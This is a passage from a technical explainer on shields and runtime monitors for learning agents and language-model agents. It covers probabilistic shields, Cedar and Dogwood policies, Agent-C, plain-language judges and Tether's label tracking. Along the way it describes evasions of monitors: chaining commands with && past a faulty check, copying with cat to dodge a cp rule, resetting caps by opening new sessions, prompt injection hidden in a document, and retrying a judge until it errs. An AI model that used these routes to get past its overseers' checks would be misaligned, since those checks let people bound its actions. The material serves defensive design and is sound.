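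A limit on each action does not limit the total risk. If a robot has a 0.37 percent chance of running out on each trip, it has about a 52 percent chance of running out at least once in 200 trips, even though the risk of each trip is well below a limit of 1 percent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that no shield can fully solve this problem. The proof uses a small example, which can be pictured as a coin toss that sends a robot into one of two rooms. In each room, the robot can take a safe action or one that is certain to cause an accident. The rule permits accidents in at most half of all runs.

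A strategy complies with the rule if it acts dangerously only in the left room or only in the right room. A shield that never interferes with a compliant strategy must therefore allow the dangerous action in either room. But then it also allows a strategy that acts dangerously in both, which always causes an accident. The chance of an accident depends on what the agent would do in every possible run, but the shield observes only the current one. Secrecy rules are hard to monitor for the same reason.

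The designer has to give something up, and Heck and colleagues choose to keep the guarantee on total risk. One of their shields starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it checks the choices it blocked and starts allowing those it can without letting any permitted strategy exceed the limit. In the coin-toss example, it would end up allowing the dangerous action in whichever room came up first.

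The table below shows some of their results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each entry gives the chance of failure with the shield, followed by the share of the agent's proposed actions that the shield allowed. Without a shield, the agent failed in 91 percent of runs on the drone task and 48 percent on the power-management task.

| Task and limit on total risk | Worst-case shield | Limit on each action | Shield extended after each run |
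|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery, 5% | 0%; 16% allowed | 0%; 16% allowed | 5%; 25% allowed |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 0%; 16% allowed | 14%; 92% allowed | 20%; 73% allowed |
| Power management, 5% | 0%; 77% allowed | 48%; all allowed | 5%; 84% allowed |

Limiting each action gave the best result in the second row, but in the first row it was as strict as the worst-case shield, and in the third it had no effect. The designer couldn't have relied on it without checking the total risk separately.

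*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls the total risk by giving the agent a risk budget. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to every state that might come next. These budgets may not exceed the current one on average, and each must be at least as large as the unavoidable risk from that state.

Suppose the cleaning robot is in cell 2 with six units and a risk budget of 10 percent. If it moves to cell 3, it has a 90 percent chance of arriving with five units, which leaves an unavoidable risk of 2.8 percent, and a 10 percent chance of arriving with four, which leaves 27.1 percent. The average risk is 0.9 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 27.1 ≈ 5.2 percent, which is within the budget, so the robot can make the move. It can use the rest of the budget for later risks, but it can't use any part of the budget twice.

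### What happens when the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only if the model is right. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but argue that a model is necessary whenever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. If the water in their tank behaves in a way that the model rules out, this counts as a win for the controller in the game, so the shield offers no protection.

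Suppose the cleaning robot's battery ages until every step uses three units. The robot starts for home from cell 2 with five units, which is the shield's minimum. It reaches cell 1 with two units and stops before reaching the charger, although the shield allowed every step.

The designer can reduce this danger by making the model depend on fewer facts. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) considers a drone that has to visit a charger regularly while it learns a surveillance task. The charger is on a moving vehicle whose route is unknown. The method needs only the top speeds of the drone and the vehicle and a limit on disturbances such as wind. It assumes that the vehicle moves away at full speed, and corrects the drone's course before the remaining time falls below the time the drone would need to catch up. It can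 enforce this deadline because it can steer the drone, which a monitor that only refuses actions cannot do. The guarantee still fails if the vehicle is faster than the designer assumed.

### Checking the model during the run

Software can also check whether the world still behaves as the model predicts. ModelPlex does this for machines such as cars and robots, whose movements obey known equations. An engineer first proves that a controller is safe under those equations, and ModelPlex turns the proof into checks that run while the machine operates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) applies this method to learning agents.

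*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an approach that uses two monitors. The controller monitor checks the agent's actions. For a car, the proof might establish one condition under which accelerating is safe and another for braking, and the monitor checks the condition for whichever action the agent proposes. The model monitor checks the model against the world by testing whether the car has moved in a way that the model's equations allow.

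While both checks pass, the agent can pursue its reward. When the model monitor detects a mismatch, the agent stops trying to be efficient and tries to learn how to return to a situation the model covers. Fulton and Platzer call this justified speculative control, and they explored several versions of it in a simple model of a car that adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that the monitors can run during training and after it, so the agent can learn which actions they will block.

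A model monitor can detect a false assumption only once something contradicts it. In the ageing-battery example, the monitor would raise the alarm after the first three-unit step. By then, the robot would be in cell 1 with two units left, and it would need three to get home. If it had started with two more units, the alarm would have come in time. A designer who relies on such alarms therefore needs a shield with some margin, and that shield will block more actions while the model is still right.

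### Building uncertainty into the shield

When the designer doesn't know the probabilities in the model, software can estimate them from data. The estimates will be somewhat wrong, especially with little data, and a shield that treats them as exact may allow actions that are too risky.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range that very probably contains the true value. Its shield uses a risk budget like the one above, but calculates risk with every probability at the worst value in its range. If all the ranges contain the true values, every strategy the shield allows stays within the risk limit.

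Suppose someone has recorded 100 of the cleaning robot's steps, ten of which used two units. The standard 95 percent range for the probability of a two-unit step is about 5 to 18 percent. At the top of that range, the trip to cell 3 with six units has a risk of about 15 percent, so a robot with a budget of 10 percent is not allowed to go. With 10,000 recorded steps and the same proportion, the top of the range falls to about 10.6 percent and the risk to 5.8 percent, so the robot is allowed to go even though the floor and the battery have not changed.

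Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pac-Man. They sampled every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator. For comparison, they built one shield from the true probabilities and another from simple estimates.

- The shield built from simple estimates often broke the risk limit when samples were few or moderate in number, even though its agents earned high rewards.
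- The robust shields met the limit in all the tests. With few samples they cost the agent some reward, but the loss shrank as samples accumulated, and the results approached those of the shield built from the true probabilities.
- In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit at all.

The experiment measured safety on 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs. That is too little data to detect a small excess over the limit, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the experiment is.

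The method still needs an assumption about events that have never been observed. If a step has never used three units in 20,000 trials, we can infer that this is rare, but not that it is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. In the second case, a large enough sample is very likely to include every possible transition.

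### Repairing a specification

Sometimes the model's logic is wrong, and better probabilities would not correct it. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high but stay off when methane is present, because it could cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action available to the shield breaks a rule.

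Georgescu and colleagues write such specifications in a form of temporal logic called GR(1), which lists assumptions about the environment separately from the guarantees the system must provide. Software can build a controller from a GR(1) specification in polynomial time, whereas building one from a specification in full linear temporal logic can take doubly exponential time. A GR(1) specification also includes goals the system must be able to reach again and again, such as clearing the water. The shield can't make the agent pursue these goals, but it blocks actions that would make them permanently unreachable.

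Their system watches for events that contradict an assumption. When one occurs, it pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they are consistent with what has happened. In the mine, it drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
2. A second program checks whether any controller could still provide all the guarantees.
3. If none could, that program works out how the environment would defeat every controller, and the learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees. The pump now has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.
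4. The system builds a new shield and the agent resumes.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where the original assumption was true and then tested them where it was false. They ran the training ten times for each learning agent. Rewards in this task are negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Average reward in the test | Share of runs that complied with the repaired rules |
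|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller built from the original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent whose shield allows everything when no action is safe | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the self-repairing shield | −765 | 100% |

The learning agent scored 93 points lower when it complied than when it had no shield. The fixed controller, which also complied, scored another 253 points lower because it followed a single cautious strategy and never adjusted it to the reward.

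A second test used a version of Seaquest in which the submarine's oxygen ran out twice as fast below a certain level. Shields built from the original oxygen model failed almost every time. The self-repairing shield always kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, and its agent scored 59 points on average, compared with 76 for an agent whose shield used the correct model from the start. With only five training runs each, this difference may be due to chance. Two standard methods that train an agent to respect a limit without a shield were just as safe, but they scored only 20 and 22 because their agents learned to do very little.

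The 100 percent compliance in the mine is with the repaired rules, which let the water rise while methane is present. That is probably the right choice, since an explosion is worse than a flood. But the specification doesn't rank the two, and in another system the repair might weaken the guarantee that people care about most. People can at least read and review the changes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) takes a more limited approach. It keeps the structure of the safety proof fixed and adjusts only certain numbers within set bounds, so it could update the figure for how much charge a step uses but couldn't drop a rule.

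### Shields for language-model agents

Many rules for language-model agents don't require a monitor to look ahead. If the agent can stop at any moment without breaking the rule, the monitor can wait for the forbidden call and refuse it. For example, it can block the inventory upload whatever the agent did earlier. In the safety game, doing nothing is always a winning move for such an agent, so the software never has to remove a state that complies with the rule. The cleaning robot can't rely on stopping because its battery drains even while it stands still.

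A monitor has to look ahead when an agent starts something that keeps running on its own. Suppose an agent may spend 100 dollars and rents a server for 10 dollars an hour, and shutting the server down can take two hours. The monitor has to start the shutdown by the time the bill reaches 80 dollars, and it should block a second rental if the remaining money wouldn't cover shutting down both servers. This is the battery problem again, and a designer could build a shield for it from just the prices and shutdown times.

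The malicious hook that Hempel and colleagues describe also acts later, when someone saves a change to the code. To block it in advance, a shield would need a model of what the script will do, and nobody has such a model for arbitrary programs.

The size of the model is another obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state, which restricts it to small state spaces, and the largest model in Heck and colleagues' experiments had about 87,000 states. An office agent's surroundings include the contents of every mailbox, file and web page it can reach. A designer can leave out whatever doesn't affect the rule, but the software must then translate each observation into a state of the simplified model. This is easy for a robot in a grid, where the software reads off the robot's coordinates, but for an agent handling email it might take a fallible classifier like the one Ray's rule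 about personal data needs.

Learning the model from data is no easier. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could sample each action in each state thousands of times because they had a simulator. A company can't send the same email to a real customer 20,000 times to find out how they might respond. Even a very large record of ordinary use would be little help in modeling an attacker who writes a web page to produce an outcome that has never occurred.

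The designer could instead assume the worst and include every possible effect of every tool in the model. If a shell command might do anything, the only winning move in the safety game is then not to run it. The corridor shield excluded cell 3 because a step might use two units. If a step might use any amount, the robot could never leave the charger.

A list of safe actions is also harder to provide. A robot in a grid has a handful of moves, but an agent writing an email has too many possible texts for the harness to list all the acceptable ones. The harness can still hide a whole tool from the model, but it usually has to check each call after the model has written it.

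Without a usable model of the environment, the designer has only the automaton for the rule itself. Like Schneider's two-state monitor, this automaton can stay small no matter how complicated the environment is.

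## How are rules about tool calls written?

A company without a usable model of the agent's surroundings can still write rules about the agent's tool calls. Several languages exist for this, and they differ mainly in how much of the trace a rule can refer to. A rule from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with written company policies, illustrates the differences. Under this rule, the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that none of its flights has been flown.

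Suppose the agent has two tools that each take a reservation number. `cancel` cancels the reservation, and `none_flown` returns "true" if none of the reservation's flights has departed.

### Rules about a single call

The simplest policy is an allowlist, which names the tools an agent may use. The agent can cancel any reservation if the list includes `cancel`, and none otherwise.

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), allows finer distinctions. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a given user on a given resource, and it can add conditions on the call's arguments. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that permits a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's tier comes from a login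 token that the model cannot alter. The model writes the order quantity, but entering a false number has little benefit because the tool then processes an order of that size.

The airline rule doesn't fit this pattern. An author could add an argument to `cancel` for whether any flight has departed, and permit the call only if the value is "no". But the model would fill in that argument, and a mistaken or manipulated model could enter "no" without checking.

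Cedar cannot check the earlier calls either. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what came before. The airline's own software could look up the flights and attach the result to each request for Cedar to test. That would arguably be a better rule, since it tests whether a flight has departed, not whether the agent looked. But someone has to program a lookup for every fact a rule needs.

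These limits allow software to analyse Cedar policies before anyone uses them. The software translates the rules into formulas and finds, for example, a rule that can never apply because it requires a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and someone edits it so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. Although the edit adds a condition, the new version allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives the ability to compare policies as one reason why the chip maker NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents.

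Progent, a research language from 2025, also permits or forbids calls by tool name and arguments, so it has the same problem with the airline rule. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* that a language model can rewrite Progent's rules during a run. This could fit the rules to the task, but any guarantee then covers only the rules the model wrote.

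### Rules with a trigger and a response

*Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced AgentSpec, whose rules have three parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to test, and a response. For instance, when an agent starts a payment, a rule can test whether the amount exceeds a threshold and, if so, require the user to confirm it. A rule can also ask the model to re-examine its plan, but this gives no guarantee because it is only a request.

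In this form, the trigger of the airline rule is a call to `cancel`. The condition is that the agent has not successfully checked that reservation, and the response is to block the call or bring in an employee. The condition is the hard part because the software has to find an earlier call with the same reservation number and the right result. Kamath and colleagues, who tested AgentSpec on airline tasks, report that it failed to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. They also point out that its rules cannot refer to the state of the tools, such as the records in a booking database.

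### The airline rule as a formula

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, a system that verifies an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, write the airline rule as a first-order formula over the whole trace. With shorter names, it is

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoneFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀c : Cancel. | For every call c to the cancellation tool, |
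| ∃c′ : NoneFlown. | there is a call c′ to the checking tool such that |
| c′ ≺ c | c′ came before c, |
| ∧ | and |
| c′.rid = c.rid | both calls had the same reservation number, |
| ∧ | and |
| c′.r = true | the check returned "true". |

Leaving out any of the three conditions would open a gap, as some short traces show:

| Trace | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel A | violation | The agent made no check. |
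| Check B ("true"), cancel A | violation | The check was for another reservation. |
| Check A ("false"), cancel A | violation | A flight had already departed. |
| Cancel A, check A ("true") | violation | The check came too late. |
| Check A ("true"), cancel A | complies | All three conditions hold. |
| Check A at 9:00 ("true"), flight departs at 9:30, cancel A at 9:45 | complies | The formula does not limit the age of a check. |

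The rule is a safety property, and only a call to `cancel` can violate it, so a monitor that records successful checks can enforce it. The last trace shows a fault in the rule itself, because a monitor would enforce the formula perfectly and still let the agent cancel a reservation that includes a flight that has already been flown.

### Adding time limits with Dogwood

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on the agent's history. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes its use in AgentCore, the company's service for running agents, and includes a rule that permits a sale of shares only after a matching approval. The airline rule has the same shape. With shortened names, it could look like this:

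```
permit (principal, action == "Cancel", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 10m "NoneFlown"::response {
        eventResource: resource,
        input.rid: context.input.rid,
        output.noneFlown: true
    }
};
```

`formerly within 10m` means a matching event occurred in the last ten minutes, so the 9:00 check no longer permits a cancellation at 9:45. A flight could still leave between the check and the cancellation, but the two can now be at most ten minutes apart.

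Dogwood records a request when the agent makes an authorized call, and a response when the tool succeeds. The airline rule uses `response` because it depends on the result of the check. A spending cap has to count requests instead. InfoQ describes AWS's example of an agent that sends three transfers of $2,000 at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up responses, all three transfers pass because no response has arrived yet, whereas the monitor refuses the third if the rule adds up requests.

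Dogwood can also compare a tool call's argument with the result of an earlier call. A rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only to an account number that a balance lookup returned earlier in the session, so the agent cannot invent one. Such comparisons work for exact values, but following the text of a confidential file through scripts and copies requires the kind of data tracking that Sistla and colleagues built into Tether.

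In AgentCore, Dogwood's history covers only one session, and the calling software chooses the session's identifier. A caller can reset a cap by starting a new session, so AWS warns that such a cap is not a security control against a determined caller. The airline rule is less fragile, because in a new session the monitor has no record of a check and blocks cancellation until the agent makes one. In general, losing history makes a monitor stricter if the rule requires an earlier event, and more lenient if the rule forbids something after an earlier event, as "no upload after reading the inventory" does.

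AgentCore also limits each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, each with up to three temporal operators and windows of up to 24 hours, so a policy can enforce a daily cap but not a monthly one. A more serious limitation, according to InfoQ, is that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Anyone writing rules that depend on history therefore loses the automatic search for contradictions and the comparison of versions.

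### Checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, a monitor that works while the model is still generating a tool call and makes the model choose again if the call would break a rule. Its language has five basic forms, where P and Q are tools:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall | Every call to P meets a condition. |
| Exists | At least one call to P meets a condition. |
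| Before | Whenever the agent calls P, it must have called Q earlier. |
| After | Whenever the agent calls P, it must call Q later. |
| Seq | The agent must call P and then Q at some point in the run. |

Authors can add conditions on arguments and join the forms with "and", "or" and "not". The airline rule is a Before rule:

```
Before(cancel(rid = a), True,
       f: none_flown(rid = b), a == b && output(f) == "true")
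```

The word `True` means the rule applies to every cancellation. A Seq rule would be wrong here, because it would require every run to include a cancellation, even if the customer only wanted to change seats.

Rules can also use `state`, which runs a read-only lookup supplied by the tool's developer. The airline could add a precondition to `cancel` requiring that the booking records show no flown flight at that moment. This would deal with the 9:30 departure directly. It assumes, as Kamath and colleagues state explicitly, that no other process changes the tools' records during the run.

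Agent-C translates every rule into first-order logic. The airline rule becomes almost the same formula as above, with numbered positions in the trace in place of the symbol ≺. To test a proposed call, it writes the trace so far as a list of facts, adds the new call at the end, and passes facts and rules to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together:

facts about the trace ∧ rules

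Suppose the agent looked up reservation A at step 1 and now proposes to cancel it at step 2. The rule requires a successful check before step 2, but the facts show only a lookup at step 1. This contradicts the rule, so Agent-C rejects the call. The facts don't constrain later steps, so a rule that every opened file must later be closed doesn't fail just because a file is still open. In Bauer and colleagues' three-verdict scheme, Agent-C rejects a call when the verdict is "violated" and lets the agent continue when it is "not yet known".

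With an open-weight model, which developers can run on their own machines, the procedure goes as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments, in a fixed format. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C discards only that argument and the model writes it again.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C runs any state lookups the rules need and has Z3 check the result.
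3. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool's name and the model chooses again, with a penalty on repeating the rejected choice.
4. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error message in place of a call, and the model can take it into account in its next step.

Commercial providers don't give access to the probabilities that backtracking requires, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt to their models after each rejection. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. It completed 42 percent of retail tasks with backtracking and 37 percent with repeated prompts. Repeating the prompts also took about two-thirds more output text.

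The main tests used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Kamath and colleagues wrote the companies' policies in Agent-C's language and in AgentSpec's. They also gave the policy text to DynaGuard, a small language model trained to judge whether an agent is following written rules. In the table below, conformance is the percentage of runs with no rule violation, and utility is the percentage in which the agent also completed the task.

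| Model and guardrail | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
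| GPT-5 alone | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |

Perfect conformance is expected from the design, since Agent-C refuses every call that would break the rules as its authors encoded them. The utility figures are more informative. Strict enforcement didn't reduce the number of useful runs, and it doubled that number for Qwen3-32B. Part of the gain comes from counting a run as a failure if it completes the task by breaking a rule. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, and every combination of model and guardrail completed fewer than half of the tasks.

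Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 hostile tasks for each company, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29 percent of the retail tasks and 12 percent of the airline tasks. With Agent-C, no model carried out any of the harmful requests. These models date from 2025. Newer ones probably resist more of the attacks, but Shang and colleagues' tests of Claude Sonnet 5 suggest they don't resist all of them.

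With Agent-C's checks, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on an ordinary task, compared with 333 seconds without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. Agent-C used about 3 percent more graphics memory than the unguarded agent, while DynaGuard used 20 percent more because it runs a second language model.

Agent-C's guarantee has two limits that the scores don't reflect. If the agent tries to stop while a file is still open, Agent-C can only mark the run as having ended in error. An encoded rule may also be weaker than the sentence it came from. For example, the retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the encoded rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so on its own it would not stop a refund to a stranger's gift card.

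### How rules combine, and what happens when none applies

A real policy contains many rules, and several may apply to the same call. Cedar and Dogwood both combine them as follows:

allowed ⇔ (at least one permit applies) ∧ (no forbid applies)

The order of the rules makes no difference. Adding a forbid rule can only reduce what the agent may do, so a security team can add one without reading the other rules, although it may block more than the team intended. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the first rule has no effect.

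Adding a permit can only extend what the agent may do, and one matching permit is enough to allow a call. This makes the Dogwood version of the airline rule vulnerable to later changes. If a colleague later permitted all calls made on behalf of platinum customers, the agent could cancel a platinum customer's reservation without any check. An author who wants an invariant should therefore write it as a forbid that applies whenever there is no recent successful check, because no later permit can override a forbid.

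If no rule applies to a call, the default decides. Under Cedar's formula the monitor refuses such a call, which is called default deny. Under default allow, the agent may do anything that no rule forbids. The two defaults handle mistakes and surprises very differently:

| Situation | Default deny | Default allow |
|---|---|---|
| The author forgets a tool. | The agent can't use it, and somebody notices when a task fails. | The agent can use it freely, and perhaps nobody notices. |
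| The airline adds a `change` tool that can remove every flight from a reservation. | The monitor blocks it until someone writes a permit. | The agent can in effect cancel reservations without a check. |
| The author misspells `cancel` in the airline rule. | The agent can't cancel anything. | The agent can cancel everything. |

The default matters more than most single rules because it covers every call the rule authors didn't think of, which for an open-ended agent may be most calls. AgentCore also hides tools that its rules would always block, so the model doesn't waste steps trying them.

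Default deny requires someone to write a permit for every legitimate use, and policy writers are tempted to avoid the work. A single rule that permits everything turns Cedar into a default-allow system. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) tested a policy with such a rule on recorded runs of a medical-records agent, and the rule accounted for 219 decisions. An error in the policy engine still blocks the agent. The paper also warns that if rules are too narrow, developers switch the protection off.

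### Rules in plain language, judged by a model

Some requirements are hard to write in any of these languages. In November 2026 Google offered a preview of semantic governance policies, which let a company's legal or compliance staff write rules in ordinary English. As Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, a language model compares each proposed call with the company's rules and the user's request. If the call fails either comparison, it doesn't run and the agent receives a denial message.

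Google's example is a finance agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses until the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

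A Cedar rule could check the email addresses, but it couldn't recognise quarterly results that the agent had paraphrased or tell whether the user wanted the drafts deleted. Knowing what the user wants is relevant to the problem Tiffany and colleagues raised, where the same transfer is the purpose of one task and theft in another. A judge that reads the user's request can treat the two differently, even if nobody foresaw either task.

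The airline rule needs no translation for such a judge, which only has to find the check in the conversation and compare the reservation numbers. A capable model would usually get this right, but Google itself cautions that verdicts may vary, recommends a trial period before enforcement, and advises customers to keep their other controls. The judge does not check responses streamed to the user piece by piece. Because it bases its decision on the conversation, text planted there by an attacker might influence the judge as well as the agent.

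DynaGuard's results show how a weak judge can both miss violations and block permitted actions. In one retail test, it let the agent disclose a customer's order before confirming the customer's identity. Qwen3-32B also completed far fewer retail tasks with DynaGuard than without it, which suggests that DynaGuard blocked a lot of legitimate work. DynaGuard has only 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model would probably do better.

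Small error rates add up over a long run, as they did over the cleaning robot's trips. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a speech in which Matt Garman, the head of AWS, made this argument about agents. It also applies to judges. If a judge wrongly blocks one legitimate call in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a run of 1,000 legitimate calls has about a 37 percent chance of none being blocked.

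A deterministic rule can also be wrong, but it fails the same way every time, so testers can find and correct the fault. Such a rule also supports conclusions that hold whatever the model does. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of a monitor that allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price. The company then knows the most it can lose on refunds, even if an attacker controls the agent completely. A judge that is right 99.9 percent of the time doesn't set such a limit, because an attacker can keep trying until it makes a mistake.

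AWS is trying to let customers write rules in plain language without needing a judge at run time. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports on Greenlight, a service that AWS previewed in December 2026. Greenlight turns customers' descriptions into deterministic rules and looks for gaps and conflicts. People can then check the fixed text for translation mistakes before the agent starts work.

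A company can also use both kinds of check on the same call. One of AWS's example policies permits a transfer only if the day's total stays under a cap, the sender is not in a blocked group, and a detector finds no account numbers in the message. If the detector misses an account number, the message gets through, but the transfer still cannot push the day's total over the cap. If the detector raises a false alarm, the monitor blocks a legitimate transfer. Each fallible check that a company adds this way therefore blocks some useful work.

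## How can a rule be enforced when the agent can run any program?

The airline rule is easy to enforce because `cancel` does only one thing, and its argument identifies the reservation. A shell is a single tool that can do almost anything the computer can. To enforce a rule against uploading the inventory, the monitor has to recognize an upload in any form. Schneider required the policy writer to include every way of sending in the definition of Send, but an agent with a shell can write a new one at any time.

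### Why the text of a command is not enough

The simplest monitor compares each command with a list of forbidden patterns. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes how this failed in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In March 2026, a faulty version checked only the first part of a command joined by `&&`, so a forbidden command could pass if a harmless one came before it. Even a monitor that matches patterns correctly can miss a command that uses Python to open a forbidden file.

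Looking at earlier commands doesn't solve the problem if the monitor can't tell what they did. Sistla and colleagues tried writing the inventory rule in Dogwood. If the agent copies files with a dedicated tool, one rule can forbid uploading a direct copy of the inventory. But the agent might copy the inventory to a temporary file and then copy that file to the report, which takes a second rule. If there are m ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to k copies takes

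m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns

If there are three ways to copy a file, blocking every chain of up to four copies takes 120 patterns, and a chain of five would still get through. A rule against uploading any file written since the agent read the inventory would catch every chain, but it would also block a status report copied from a public template.

With a general shell tool, Dogwood records each command as a string, so the rule has to contain the exact copying command. If the rule contains `cp`, an agent can evade it by copying with `cat`.

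### Running the command before deciding

Tether, the monitor that Sistla and colleagues built, judges a command by its effects. It handles each command in four steps:

1. A component called Isolate runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes it makes go to a scratch directory.
2. Isolate records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
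3. Isolate translates the system calls into a small set of abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload".
4. The policy engine checks these actions. If the policy permits all of them, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise, it discards them.

Tether must decide whether to allow each network request while the command is still running, because the program may be waiting for a reply. It holds the request, checks it against what the command has done so far, then forwards or drops it. If the command breaks a rule later, Tether can discard the command's file changes but can't recall requests it has already forwarded.

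Each of the eleven abstract actions updates the labels that Tether keeps on files and on the agent's context, which is the text the model receives as input.

| Abstract actions | What happened | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| read, recvNet | Data from a file or the network reached the agent's context. | The context's label rises to cover the data. |
| write, create | A program changed or created a file. | The file's label rises to cover the context. |
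| copy, concatenate, downloadNet | Data went into a file from one file, from several files or from the network. | The file takes the label of its sources, and the context's label stays the same. |
| delete | A program removed a file. | The file's label goes back to the lowest level. |
| sendNet, uploadNet | Data left for a network address, from the context or from a file. | None. The rules check the labels before the data leaves. |
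| escalatePrivilege | The agent gained administrator rights. | The agent's privilege level changes. |

The translation from system calls is approximate because they can show that a program read one file and then wrote another, but not what it did with the data in between. No algorithm can work this out in every case, so Isolate treats whatever a program writes as possibly containing anything it has read. It records the write as a copy if the program has read one file, and as a concatenation if it has read several. When a program prints something, Isolate treats every file the program has read as seen by the agent.

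The monitor over-approximates, tracking more flows than occur to avoid missing any. A monitor of single runs cannot enforce an information-flow policy exactly, and Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent information flow therefore enforce a stricter policy.

### Following the inventory with labels

An information flow label is a mark on data that carries over to anything derived from that data. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) connects the use of these labels in agents to a line of security research that goes back to Denning's work in 1976.

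Tether's labels have two parts. The first is confidentiality, with the levels Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. The second is whether the data comes from a trusted source, with the levels Trusted < Untrusted. When data from two sources mixes, Tether gives the result the lowest label that is at least as high as both in each part. This operation is called a join, written ⊔:

(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)

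A set of labels in which any two have such a join, and a corresponding lower bound, is called a lattice.

In the inventory example, the inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public. A simplified rule allows the agent to upload only Public files.

| Command | Abstract action | Report's label before → after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | uploadNet(report, GitHub) | Public → Public | allowed |
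| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public → Sensitive | allowed |
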